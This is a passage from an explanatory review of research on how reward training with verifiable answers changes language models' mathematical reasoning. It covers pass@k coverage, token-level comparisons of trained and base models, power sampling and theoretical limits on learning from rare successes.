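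*MATH-Beyond* addresses this shortage with school-level competition problems chosen because common open models of up to 8 billion parameters fail to solve them, even with many attempts. Two reward-trained models with 1.5 billion parameters, DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview and Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B, also did poorly on it at 1,024 attempts. The benchmark's problems come from datasets that developers use for reward training, so these two models may even have been trained on some of them.

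Yue and colleagues' main observation is that trained models almost never solve a problem their base models can't. The lists of solved problems and the further sampling for AceReason-Nemotron support this well for the models and tests they used. The argument also depends on the base models' rare successes coming from sound reasoning. Besides the AIME solutions, they read the base model's correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems.

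From this they infer that the trained model draws on abilities the base model already had. That follows if ability means solving a whole problem at least once in hundreds of attempts. Most of the test problems are short enough that a base model occasionally gets every step right, so the conclusion may not hold for much longer tasks, such as the earlier 20-step example.

The last inference, from these models to reward training in general, is the least secure. Yue and colleagues tested several families of models, but the largest in the paper has 32 billion parameters, and bigger models might explore better. In their NeurIPS talk, they added a preliminary check of Magistral-medium, a closed model from the French company Mistral that was near the frontier at the time, and reported the same pattern. They limit their claim to current open methods. On the project page, they write that they are not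 claiming reinforcement learning can't take reasoning beyond the base model, and that larger models and more data could change the result.

### Finishing, reliability and reach

Pass@k at large k doesn't explain why accuracy on a single attempt improves. Part of that gain might come from shorter answers. Tests limit how many tokens a model may write, and answers cut off at the limit count as wrong, so a model that learns to stop sooner can score higher without reasoning any better.

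*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026), a preprint by one independent researcher, separates this effect from the others. It compares 20 released models with the thinking models their reward training started from. Eighteen of the 20 have up to 7 billion parameters, and the other two have 14 and 32 billion. Developers now commonly start from thinking models, but Yue and colleagues had tested few of them.

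For a token budget B and one attempt,

pass@1(B) = finishing rate × accuracy among finished answers

Yang splits a change in pass@1 into two terms:

F = change in finishing rate × trained model's accuracy among finished answers

P = base model's finishing rate × change in accuracy among finished answers

F is the share of answers the model finishes, and P is its reliability, the share of finished answers that are right. Suppose the base model finishes 60 percent of its answers and gets half of those right, for a score of 30 percent. After training, the model finishes 90 percent and gets 60 percent of those right, for a score of 54 percent. Of the 24-point gain, finishing accounts for 18 points (0.3 × 0.6) and reliability for 6 (0.6 × 0.1). This division depends somewhat on convention. Three of the 18 points exist only because both rates rose, and Yang assigns them to finishing.

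Reach is the part of the gain that might be new knowledge. Let U be the problems on which the base model finishes all eight of its attempts and gets every one wrong, and let U′ be the problems on which the trained model does so. With n problems in the test,

reach = (1/n) × [Σ over U of the trained model's pass@1 − Σ over U′ of the base model's pass@1]

Reach includes the subtraction because a model can fail all eight attempts at a problem by chance. If the trained model solves each of six problems in U half the time, and the base model solves each of four problems in U′ half the time, then reach on a 300-problem test is (3 − 2)/300, or about 0.3 percentage points. Yang computes finishing and reliability on the problems outside U and adds the subtracted amount back to reliability, so that the three parts sum to the total change.

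All 20 models had trained on competition mathematics. Yang tested them on 300 physics problems and MATH-500, and checked the results on a harder set of 671 physics problems and on 276 recent contest problems. At budgets of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, whether the models finished their answers accounted for 82 percent of the change in scores, counting losses as well as gains. The base models often needed only more tokens. On problems where the trained models had gained at 4,000 tokens, the base models scored 44 percent at that budget and the trained models 68 percent, but the base models reached 80 percent with 64,000 tokens.

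Reward training can also lengthen answers. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, which Yang included for contrast, started from a model that wrote short answers and learned to write longer ones. The share of answers it finished within 2,000 tokens fell from 98 to 65 percent.

The result changes under the token limit each developer used in training. Sixteen of the 20 base models finished at least 93 percent of their physics answers within that limit. For those 16, greater reliability added 3.2 points on average, and finishing more answers added 0.2. For the other four, finishing more answers added 7.8 points and greater reliability added 0.2, or 2.1 counting only problems that both the base model and its trained version finished.

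These results support the objection that unequal token budgets distort comparisons, but the distortion can favour either the trained model or its base. A tight budget helps a model that learned to be brief and hurts one that learned to think at length. QuestA and two Polaris models scored below their base models on physics with a limit of 16,000 tokens, but not with the limits used in their own training. Yang recommends testing a model and its base with a limit at least as high as the one used in training. Yue and colleagues did so in their own runs, allowing up to 8,192 tokens in training and 16,384 in testing.

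Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of the four sets and averaged 0.3 points on the main physics set. Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. The base models received 56 more attempts at each of 121 of these problems and solved 87. After rereading and resampling the rest, Yang judged only 5 of the 144 to be real gains in physics.

To find out what made the trained model more reliable, Yang drew 40 physics problems that the base model solved in one to four of eight attempts and the trained model solved more often. A language model compared a successful solution with a failed one and identified the step that made the difference. On 12 problems, the solutions differed only in the form of the answer or in grading. On the others, the language model identified 26 decisive steps, and a second search found all of them in the base model's other solutions.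 In 17 cases, even the base model's wrong solutions contained the step but didn't carry it through. This is direct evidence of sharpening at the level of steps, but it depends on a language model's judgment, and no person checked the second search's results.

### How far Yang's result goes

Eight failed attempts are weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem. A base model with an 8 percent chance of success on each attempt will fail all eight about half the time. Such misses make a trained model's apparent gains more common, so too little sampling alone doesn't explain the low figure for reach. But reach is gains minus losses, so a model that gained ten problems and lost ten others would show none. The examination of the 144 problems is therefore better evidence than the average.

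The definition also leaves out some possible gains, because a problem belongs to U only if the base model finished all eight attempts. If it failed seven and ran out of tokens on the eighth, any improvement counts as finishing or reliability. Problems that the base model never got right but sometimes left unfinished account for about a tenth of the gain where the training limit was generous and a third where it was tight. Given 64,000 tokens, the base models solved fewer than half of the problems in this group that the trained models got right. Counting these problems as unsolved would raise the reach of ProRL v2, which trained for an unusually long 3,000 steps, to 6.7 points. No other model that Yang checked this way would exceed 2 points.

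The choice of physics problems also matters. For the main set, Yang kept only problems that another 8B thinking model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, sometimes solved. This filter would have removed many problems that the base models could not solve. The harder physics set was not filtered this way, and reach there was still at most 1.8 points.

It is still unclear whether reach grows with model size. Four of the five models with 7 billion parameters or more had higher reach than any smaller one, at 0.9 to 1.3 points. Some of that reach came from the strict answer checker, which rejected correct answers in an unexpected form. With a more lenient judge, the 32B model's reach fell from 1.3 points to 0.4. Two larger models are too few to establish a trend, and all 20 comparisons start from thinking models. Reward training had less to add where earlier distillation had already widened the range of problems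 those models could solve.

### Why coverage shrinks

Yue and colleagues argue that reward training doesn't expand the range of problems a language model can solve because the model has too many possible outputs to explore. They estimate the number of possible actions at about 10^768 for Go and 10^10,000 for a language model. Random exploration of such a large space would almost never earn a reward, so reward training relies on pretraining to steer the model towards sensible answers. That steering also keeps the model's attempts close to what the base model would already write. This explains why a trained model learns to solve few new problems, but not why it can no longer solve some that its base model could.

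In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for the losses. They trained two Qwen2.5-Math models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on about 40,000 mathematics problems. In the training run they chart, average accuracy on four benchmarks kept rising, but pass@256 dropped below the base model's after about 300 steps. The loss therefore occurred even with more problems than the 2,000 Yue and colleagues used.

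A model uses the same parameters for every problem, so an update for one problem also changes its answers to others. After a small training step on answer y to problem x, the probability of answer y′ to another problem x′ changes by approximately

Δ log p(y′ | x′) ≈ η × K × A

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and A is the advantage of the answer used in training. K measures whether the parameter changes that favour y would also favour y′. When K is negative, rewarding one correct answer makes the other less likely, which Nguyen and colleagues call negative interference.

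Computing K for every pair of answers would take too much computation, so the researchers measured its effects instead. They saved four of the base model's answers to each training problem and tracked their probabilities. The correct ones became less likely as training went on. Across different points in the run, larger drops of this kind on the test problems went with larger falls in pass@128. The correlation fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because a saved answer can also become less likely when the model starts to word the same solution differently.

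Interference does more harm because problems don't influence training equally. The model trains on its own samples, so common answers have more influence than rare ones. In the simplest case, with a fixed list of possible answers, the expected push on each answer is its probability multiplied by its advantage. If the model gives one correct answer a probability of 20 percent and another 2 percent, the first gets ten times the push, and its lead grows. In the ideal solution that Wu and colleagues derived, by contrast, the probability of every correct answer to a question rises by the same factor.

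The same imbalance arises between problems, because most successful rollouts come from problems the model often solves. Problems it very rarely solves often produce none, which leaves training with nothing to reinforce. If updates on the easier problems also interfere with the harder ones, the model solves the harder ones even less often. Nguyen and colleagues call the result "winner-take-all".

They give an example from Minerva. Qwen2.5-Math models solve some problems by writing code and others by reasoning in ordinary language. On the training problems, reasoning in language was more accurate at first, and training steadily shifted the model towards it. On Minerva, code had been more accurate, but the trained model used language more there too, and its performance fell on problems it had previously solved with code. The model may still have been able to write code and only stopped doing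 so.

This also helps explain why a KL penalty offers little protection. The usual penalty averages over the answers of the model being trained. Once that model rarely gives a certain correct answer, the answer barely affects the average, so dropping it entirely adds little to the penalty. Nguyen and colleagues reversed the direction of the penalty to average over the base model's answers, so that dropping an answer the base model gave often adds a lot. They combined this with training only on problems where the model's most likely answer was wrong, and called the method SELF.

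The table gives pass@256 in percent. It leaves out AIME because of the guessing problem.

| Model | Test | Base | GRPO | SELF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH-500 | 95.6 | 95.0 | 96.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Minerva | 70.7 | 65.1 | 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 96.0 | 92.8 | 97.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Minerva | 66.9 | 60.7 | 71.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 91.4 | 88.2 | 91.0 |
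| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Minerva | 49.3 | 50.7 | 57.4 |

GRPO lowered coverage in five of the six cases. SELF's coverage was higher than GRPO's in all six and higher than the base model's in four, while its accuracy on one attempt stayed within 2 points of GRPO's. The loss of coverage therefore comes at least partly from how developers choose problems and penalise drift, and they can reduce it without giving up much accuracy. It's less clear that SELF produced expansion, because these averages don't show which problems it gained, and the base model might solve those too with a few thousand attempts instead of 256.

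## Which parts of a solution reward training changes

Pass@k scores whole answers as right or wrong, so it can't show which parts reward training improved. To find out, several groups have changed a few of a base model's words or adjusted its internal state as it writes, then measured how much of the trained model's advantage the base model gains. All these experiments use open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and nearly all use mathematics problems.

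### Borrowing the trained model's tokens

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, worked mainly with Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters. They trained it with GRPO, without supervised fine-tuning, and tested it before and after on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Reward training raised single-attempt accuracy from 10.0 to 19.3 percent.

They then built a decoder, a procedure for choosing each next token, called RL-Replace. For each token, it runs both models on the problem and the answer so far and compares their most probable next tokens. If the two match, it samples the next token from the base model, and if they differ, it uses the trained model's most probable token.

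The trained model supplied only about 4 percent of the tokens, but accuracy rose to 18.4 percent. This increase was 90.5 percent of the gain from reward training, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 77 to 109 percent. On the easier MATH-500, the decoder recovered between 87 and 107 percent of the gain for three pairs of models, including one pair from the Llama family.

A token borrowed from the trained model also affects everything the base model writes after it. The base model's answers averaged 3,248 tokens, and the trained model's averaged 6,504. RL-Replace answers averaged 6,217, although the base model wrote 96 percent of each one.

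One AIME problem from 2025 asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The equation splits into two simpler ones, with 51 and 67 solutions. The pair (0, 0) solves both, so the answer is 117, not 118. The base model failed all 16 attempts. In one RL-Replace answer, just after the text reached the total of 118, the base model's first choice for the next token was a symbol that opens a new heading, while the trained model's was "Wait". The base model then wrote most of the check for overlapping solutions itself and got 117.

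### The opening word and the later choices

All 1,920 RL-Replace answers began with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word. When Zhang and colleagues made the base model start with this word and write the rest itself, accuracy rose to 13.2 percent, an increase equal to 35 percent of the gain. "Alright" contains no mathematics, so this part of the gain must come from something the base model could already do. Careful worked solutions in the pretraining text probably start with similar words.

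The later borrowed tokens added another 5.2 points. Some of that gain might have come from taking a top choice instead of sampling at random. To test this, Zhang and colleagues kept the opening word but used the base model's own first choice wherever the models disagreed. The table gives percent accuracy on the 120 problems.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2 |
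| The same, with its own first choice at disagreements | 14.7 |
| RL-Replace | 18.4 |
| Trained model | 19.3 |

Most of the later gain therefore depended on which token the trained model chose, and simple rules couldn't reproduce those choices. The trained model writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 times for the base model. But accuracy fell to 4.5 percent under a rule that forced "Wait" when the base model started a heading right after a formula. Under another rule, all 282 answers that received six or more extra "Waits" were wrong.

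It's still unclear which of the roughly 250 borrowed tokens in an answer matter. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 successful answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times. About three quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording, many of which may not have affected the result.

The base model's uncertainty is a good predictor of where the two models diverge. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on measures such as the base model's confidence in its first choice. Given one position where the models' predictions differed strongly and one where they didn't, the classifier ranked them correctly 97 to 98 percent of the time, but it can't determine which token to write at those positions.

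### Keeping the base model's variety

RL-Replace also avoided the trained model's loss of coverage. The table gives pass@256 on the same AIME problems in percent.

| Model | Base | Trained | RL-Replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 61.6 | 61.4 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.3 | 66.8 | 72.5 |

For the 4B model, the 6.1-point lead over the trained model has a confidence interval of 0.8 to 11.0. The lead over the base model is less certain because its interval includes zero. Mixing whole answers didn't have the same effect. When Zhang and colleagues sent 92 percent of attempts to the trained model and the rest to the base model, accuracy matched RL-Replace but pass@256 was only 61.5 percent.

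The comparison gives each method the same number of attempts, but RL-Replace uses more computing because it runs both models at every step. Luck may also explain part of its lead, since it produced a wider range of final answers than the trained model did, and random guessing alone would give a pass@256 of about 23 percent on AIME. Still, the result suggests that developers could keep many of the trained model's better choices without losing as much variety.

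### Power sampling

If reward training only makes a model favour answers it already considers probable, it should be possible to get the same result without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this with power sampling. They raise the base model's probability for each complete answer x to a power α and rescale:

new probability of x = p(x)^α / Σ p(x′)^α

where the sum runs over all possible answers x′. With α = 4, the value they used, an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. The method uses no checker.

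Lowering the temperature differs from power sampling because it sharpens each token choice separately. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.4 to a single answer that starts with A, and 0.2 to each of three answers that start with B. With α = 2, lowering the temperature squares the total probability of each first token, which gives 0.4² = 0.16 for A and 0.6² = 0.36 for B, so it favours B. Power sampling squares the probability of each complete answer before adding them, which gives 0.16 for A and 3 × 0.2² = 0.12 for B, so it favours A, the token that leads to the most probable complete answer.

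No one can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate the result. Their method drafts part of an answer, picks a random point, and has the model rewrite everything after it. It accepts or rejects the new version based on the two versions' probabilities, corrected for how likely the model was to propose each. This uses about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

On MATH-500, power sampling raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.6 to 74.8 percent, close to GRPO's 78.5 percent. Lowering the temperature alone gave 69.0 percent, so it produced two thirds of GRPO's gain.

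Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models and a limit of 8,192 tokens instead of the original 3,072. The figures are accuracy in percent.

| Test | Model | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | Reward-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 71.1 | 73.5 | 84.4 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B | 76.0 | 78.5 | 89.3 |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-4B | 10.0 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-8B | 20.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
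| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B | 9.6 | 13.8 | 22.9 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-8B | 20.8 | 20.4 | 26.3 |

The gain on MATH-500 was much smaller than in the original study, partly because ordinary sampling here already used a reduced temperature of 0.6. On AIME, power sampling gave no consistent gain. It raised the 4B model's score on AIME 2025, but only to the level the model reached by always taking its most probable token.

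Long answers seem to be part of the problem. On AIME, power sampling raised the share of answers that ended in repetition from 6.7 to 13.1 percent. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so a method that favours probable text can get stuck in it. Ten rewrites per block may also be too few for long answers, in which case a closer approximation would improve the results.

More basically, favouring probable answers helps only when they are also more likely to be right. On a hard problem, the most probable answer may be a common mistake. Reward training can use a checker to reward the rare correct answer instead, so it could still be sharpening the base model on AIME even though power sampling fails there.

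### Sparse policy selection

Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) go further in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* and argue that reward training selects among abilities the base model already has. They compared four pairs of base and trained models on MATH-500. The models' most probable tokens differed at 1 to 4 percent of positions, and the trained model's was almost always among the base model's top five. At these positions, the base model's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over the possible next tokens, was 8 to 13 times as high as elsewhere.

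Replacing the base model's token with the trained model's at every disagreement reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly. This was guaranteed because both models always output their most likely token, so the replacements recreated the trained model's answer word for word. The control was more informative, with random alternatives at the same positions giving no improvement.

Their better evidence comes from ReasonMaxxer, a training method that takes little compute. It samples 20 answers to each of 150 problems from the base model and keeps 50 problems that have both right and wrong answers. At high-entropy positions, training makes the tokens of right answers more probable and those of wrong answers less probable. Elsewhere, it keeps the model close to the base model. It trains only an add-on with less than 1 percent as many parameters as the model.

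ReasonMaxxer raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 from 58.6 to 70.6 percent. Two released models that other groups had trained from the same base with reinforcement learning scored 65.6 and 73.2 percent. ReasonMaxxer cost about $5, and Akgül and colleagues put the cost of the other two at about $600 and $6,300. Some of their comparisons look less reliable. One reward-trained model scored 92 percent on the easy GSM8K but only 5 percent on AMC23, far below its base model, which suggests that the test setup didn't suit it.

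Akgül and colleagues call the method free of reinforcement learning. It leaves out repeated sampling from a changing model, but it still uses a checker and weights answers by the same advantage as GRPO. Even so, the result is strong evidence for sharpening. A right-or-wrong verdict carries at most one bit of information, so the 1,000 training answers gave the model at most 1,000 bits about which answers were correct. That is far too little to teach much mathematics, so most of what produced the gain must already have been in the base model.

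### Learning when to use a skill

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, intervened on the base model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They grouped the sentences in a trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 kinds, based on the activations that accompany each sentence. The kinds correspond to operations such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they found a vector that, when added to the base model's activations, makes the model more likely to write that kind of sentence.

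In the combined system, the base model writes the answer. When the base and trained models predict different tokens, the trained model's activations determine which kind of step should come next, and the software adds the matching steering vector. For four models trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, the system recovered on average about 76 percent of the difference in accuracy between the base and trained models, while steering only 5 to 12 percent of tokens. For four distilled models, it recovered 11 percent.

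Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use operations it already has, while distillation adds new ones. This fits the earlier finding that distillation raises the whole pass@k curve. The 11 percent is harder to interpret, because distillation might instead change the model in ways that 15 vectors can't capture. The 76 percent depends partly on the trained model, which chooses the kind of step throughout. The vectors may also carry some of what that model learned, because the researchers fitted them to predict its tokens.

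### Random rewards and the choice of model

Some of the gain from reward training doesn't need a meaningful reward. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, describes an experiment in which Shao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so they can't have taught the model any mathematics.

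The effect depended heavily on the model family. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a contest held after the model's release. The review lists three competing explanations. First, GRPO's limits on each update may strengthen behaviors the model already has, such as reasoning in code. Second, the model may have memorized test problems. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6 percent of them, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. Third, stronger models may benefit more, since some models outside the Qwen family also gained.

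*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows that the effect can also vary within a model family. It applied reward training on artificial arithmetic problems to versions of OLMo 2 saved at different points in pretraining. Even correct rewards barely improved the early versions, but they did improve later ones. Some runs with random rewards also reached high accuracy, but only when they started from versions saved in mid-training, the stage after the main pretraining.

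Much of the evidence for sharpening comes from Qwen2.5 models and older tests such as MATH-500. When these models improve on these tests, the rise in accuracy may be weak evidence of what they learned from the reward, so researchers should repeat important results with other model families and newer problems.

### Where answers narrow

Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, examined where in an answer a trained model loses alternative solutions. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, because software can list every solution. To make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9, for example, one can start with "4 ×" or "5 −". Zhou and Li call this first number and operation the entrance, and split the chance of success in two:

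chance of solving through an entrance = chance of choosing it × chance of finishing from it

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO. Between steps 50 and 275, single-attempt accuracy rose from 5.1 to 28.5 percent, while the share of all valid solutions the model found in 320 attempts fell from 33.7 to 11.1 percent. By step 275, the model had mostly stopped choosing the other entrances. It solved a puzzle through an entrance picked by the researchers in only 1.8 percent of attempts when it had to write the entrance itself, but in 21.2 percent when they wrote it. With the entrance supplied, the model had succeeded in 11.3 percent of attempts at step 50, so it had become better at finishing solutions that it rarely started.

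Coverage fell later in training, but pass@256 rose from 22.8 to 38.5 percent over the whole run. Before reward training, the base model rarely wrote answers in a valid format and found only 9.7 percent of the solutions. Training first widened the range of solutions, probably in large part by teaching the format, and then narrowed it again.

Zhou and Li found the same early narrowing in ordinary mathematics. After reward training, the entropy of the first calculation across repeated answers was 30 percent lower for a 7B Qwen model and 41 percent lower for a 14B one. OLMo 3, which had already had supervised fine-tuning and preference training, kept most of its variety during reward training while its accuracy rose. So a trained model may still be able to complete a solution that has disappeared from its samples if it is given the first step.

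### From few changed tokens to nothing new

These experiments show that reward training changes few of a model's choices, but the model may still have learned something new. A strong chess player usually makes moves that a weaker player would also have considered, but is better at picking them. Similarly, a new proof can consist entirely of individually unsurprising tokens, so finding each token among the base model's top five doesn't show that the base model could have written the proof.

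Better odds at a few choices can also greatly improve the odds of solving the whole problem, as in the earlier 20-step example. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) represents reward training as a change in how often a model selects each reasoning strategy. It proves that such training can expand or contract coverage within a finite number of attempts, depending on the conditions.

The skill may be knowing which choice to make. "Wait" helped after the total of 118 because the two sets of solutions could overlap, but forcing the word in by rule made answers worse. RL-Replace and the system built by Venhoff and colleagues both work only because a trained model reads each partial answer and makes the choice. They therefore show that the trained model contributes few tokens, but not how hard that contribution would be to learn.

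ReasonMaxxer is better evidence on that question, and it suggests that much of the skill is easy to learn from the base model's own successes and failures. But it trained on 50 problems that the base model sometimes solved, and it was compared mostly with short or modest training runs. A more direct test would apply the step-by-step sampling described earlier to the decisive choices, and include problems that the base model never solves.

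## Why reward teaches little on problems the model never solves

In reward training, a model learns from differences in reward between its own attempts at a problem. If every attempt fails, the rewards are all the same and have no effect. Several groups have used this observation to prove theorems about how far reward training can take a model. Real training breaks some of the theorems' assumptions, so the limit is less strict than it first looks. The experiments in this section use open models with at most 8 billion parameters and toy models built to match the theory.

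### A group of failures

In GRPO, the reward part of the update for one problem is

update = (1/G) Σ A × ∇ log p(rollout)

Here G is the number of rollouts in the group, A is each rollout's advantage, and ∇ log p(rollout) is the direction to move the parameters to make that rollout more probable.

If all eight rollouts in a group fail, every reward is 0 and so is the mean. Every advantage is therefore 0, and so is the sum. (The standard deviation is also 0, so the software usually adds a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing zero by zero.) Scoring wrong answers −1 instead of 0 makes no difference, because the mean would also be −1. If the run has a KL penalty, only the penalty contributes to the update, and it pulls the model back towards the reference. Some recipes, such as DAPO, discard these groups.

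An attempt that went wrong in its last line therefore counts the same as one that was nonsense from the start.

### The wait for a first success

If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, a group of G rollouts contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^G, which is the formula for pass@k with k = G. When p is 0.001 and each group has eight rollouts, this probability is about 0.8 percent, so the model needs about 125 visits to the problem on average before it learns anything from the reward. When p is one in a million, it needs about 125,000. Larger groups reduce the number of visits but leave the total number of rollouts about the same. With 64 rollouts per group, the first success at p = 0.001 takes about 16 visits, which is still roughly 1,000 rollouts.

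Few runs return to a problem that often. R1-Zero's 10,400 steps allowed 332,800 visits. If all of them had gone to DeepSeek's 26,000 mathematics questions, the model would have met each question about 13 times and made about 205 attempts at it. With that many attempts, the model would have had about a 19 percent chance of solving a problem at least once if its success rate was one in a thousand, and a 0.02 percent chance if it was one in a million.

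The average size of the push also shrinks with the success rate. Basic policy-gradient training, which GRPO refines, follows

∇(success rate) = success rate × average of ∇ log p(rollout) over correct rollouts

so the expected push falls towards zero as the success rate does. GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives a lone success among eight a large advantage of +2.65, but it can't make the success arrive any sooner.

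*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a deliberately simple task, in which models were rewarded only for producing one exact line of film dialogue. Qwen2-7B started by producing the line in about 3.5 percent of attempts, made no progress for 40 steps, and then learned it. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5 percent and never learned it. When Clay and colleagues changed the starting rate directly, models first fine-tuned on the line learned it quickly, while models first trained to avoid it failed completely.

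The 0.5 percent figure isn't a general threshold. The two models differ in size as well as starting rate, and a model that writes the line once in 200 attempts should eventually earn the reward in a long enough run. But the experiment shows that the starting rate itself matters, because fine-tuning the same model in opposite directions gave opposite results.

### What the leash theorem rules out

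Wu and colleagues prove that if a model trains only on its own samples, reward training can't discover a correct answer to which the base model gives a probability of exactly zero. As the number of attempts goes to infinity, the trained model's pass@k therefore can't exceed the base model's. But a softmax never produces an exact zero, so pass@k approaches 100 percent for both models on any problem that has a correct answer short enough to write. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a second theorem about answers that the base model could produce but almost never does.

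The second theorem limits the probability that such an answer can have after one more update. With β as the strength of the KL penalty, the bound is

new probability ≤ γ + (1 − γ) × e^(1/β) × (τ + √(2δ))

The threshold τ is the probability below which an answer counts as negligible, and δ is the largest KL divergence from the base model that the trained model has reached so far. The parameter γ is the share of probability that the update takes from a separate source of exploration, and it is zero in ordinary runs.

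This bound only restricts models that have barely moved. KL divergence adds up over the tokens of an answer, so an average drift of 0.001 per token comes to 1 over 1,000 tokens. The square root is then 1.41, which puts the bound above 1, where it no longer restricts a probability. For the bound to keep an answer's probability below 1 percent, the total drift would have to stay under 0.00005, even if the factor e^(1/β) were as small as 1. With the β of 0.04 from *DeepSeekMath*, that factor is about 72 billion. The theorem is therefore a poor explanation of why actual training runs find few new solutions.

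Wu and colleagues have since revised the paper and changed its subtitle from why reward training "may not" escape its origin to why it "may or may not". They added a result more favorable to reward training. Under the ideal reweighting described earlier, in which every correct answer to a question gains probability by the same factor, pass@k can't fall at any k, and a question the base model almost never solved can become practical to solve. They also withdrew a claim that reward training always makes a model's output less varied. For example, if a model gives a wrong answer 90 percent of the time and the right one 10 percent, changing both to 50 percent makes its output more varied.

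So the losses of coverage that researchers have measured must come from the ways real training differs from the ideal. Real training uses a limited number of samples, and it changes parameters that all problems share.

### Sharpening without a checker

Rare answers also cause difficulty in theory that involves no checker. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) uses "sharpening" in a narrower sense than the rest of this debate. In its setup, the model provides its own reward, which is the logarithm of the probability that the base model gives an answer. A perfectly sharpened model always writes the base model's most probable complete answer.

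Sampling one answer at a time is a slow way to find that answer, because even the most probable long answer can be rare. Huang and colleagues measure the difficulty with a coverage coefficient:

C = average over prompts of 1 / (base probability of the most probable answer)

If the most probable answer to every prompt has a probability of 0.001, then C is 1,000. They prove that, in the worst case, an algorithm that learns only by sampling from the base model and looking up the probabilities of those samples needs at least

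constant × C × log(number of candidate models) / (ε² × (1 + log(C/ε)))

samples to sharpen the model on all but a share ε of prompts. Apart from the logarithm, the cost grows in proportion to C. A simple method comes close to this minimum: sample many answers to each prompt, keep the most probable one, and fine-tune on those.

Huang and colleagues also analyse a version that uses reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Its ideal result is the base distribution raised to the power 1 + 1/β, the same distribution that Karan and Du approximate with power sampling. Karan and Du's power of 4 corresponds to a β of one third.

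Huang and colleagues point out that this kind of self-reward can't create information the model lacks. That argument doesn't apply to RLVR, where the checker supplies information the model doesn't have. Their lower bound also depends on drawing every sample from the unchanged base model. When they let the learner explore deliberately, with a bonus for trying answers it had little information about, they proved results that don't depend on C, but only for sets of models with a helpful structure.

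### The base-model barrier

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, return to training with a checker and ask how many checks training needs. They use a model simple enough to allow proofs, which writes responses of N tokens and picks each token from k possibilities. It scores each possible next token as w · φ, where φ is a fixed list of numbers describing the problem, the text so far and that token, and w is the list of weights that training adjusts. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In a real language model, φ would be the output of the deep network below the last layer, and training would change it too.

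Each problem has exactly one correct response, and the outcome reward is 1 only if all N tokens match it. The last assumption is that some set of weights w*, scaled to length 1, always puts the correct next token ahead of every other by a margin γ:

w* · φ(correct token) ≥ w* · φ(any other token) + γ

A perfect model therefore exists, and a larger margin makes it easier to find.

For problems that the base model solves with probability at least α, training can raise the success rate to 1 − ε with about (1/α + 1/ε)/γ² calls to the checker, ignoring logarithmic factors. The 1/α term is only 100 when α is 1 percent, but it grows to a trillion when α is one in a trillion, which makes training infeasible.

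To bring down the average error over all problems, training also has to deal with the ones that the base model almost never solves. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu describe these with the likelihood quantile, Q(ε). Sort the problems by the base model's chance of solving them, start from the hardest, and go up the list until you have passed a share ε of them. The chance of success at that point is Q(ε). Reducing the average error to ε takes about

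(1/Q(ε) + 1/ε) / γ²

calls to the checker, except that 1/Q(ε) never needs to exceed k^N, the number of possible responses. Suppose a base model solves 95 percent of problems at least one time in ten and the other 5 percent one time in a trillion. For a target error of 6 percent, 1/Q is at most 10. For a target of 4 percent, it is a trillion. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that no algorithm using only outcome rewards can do much better in the worst case.

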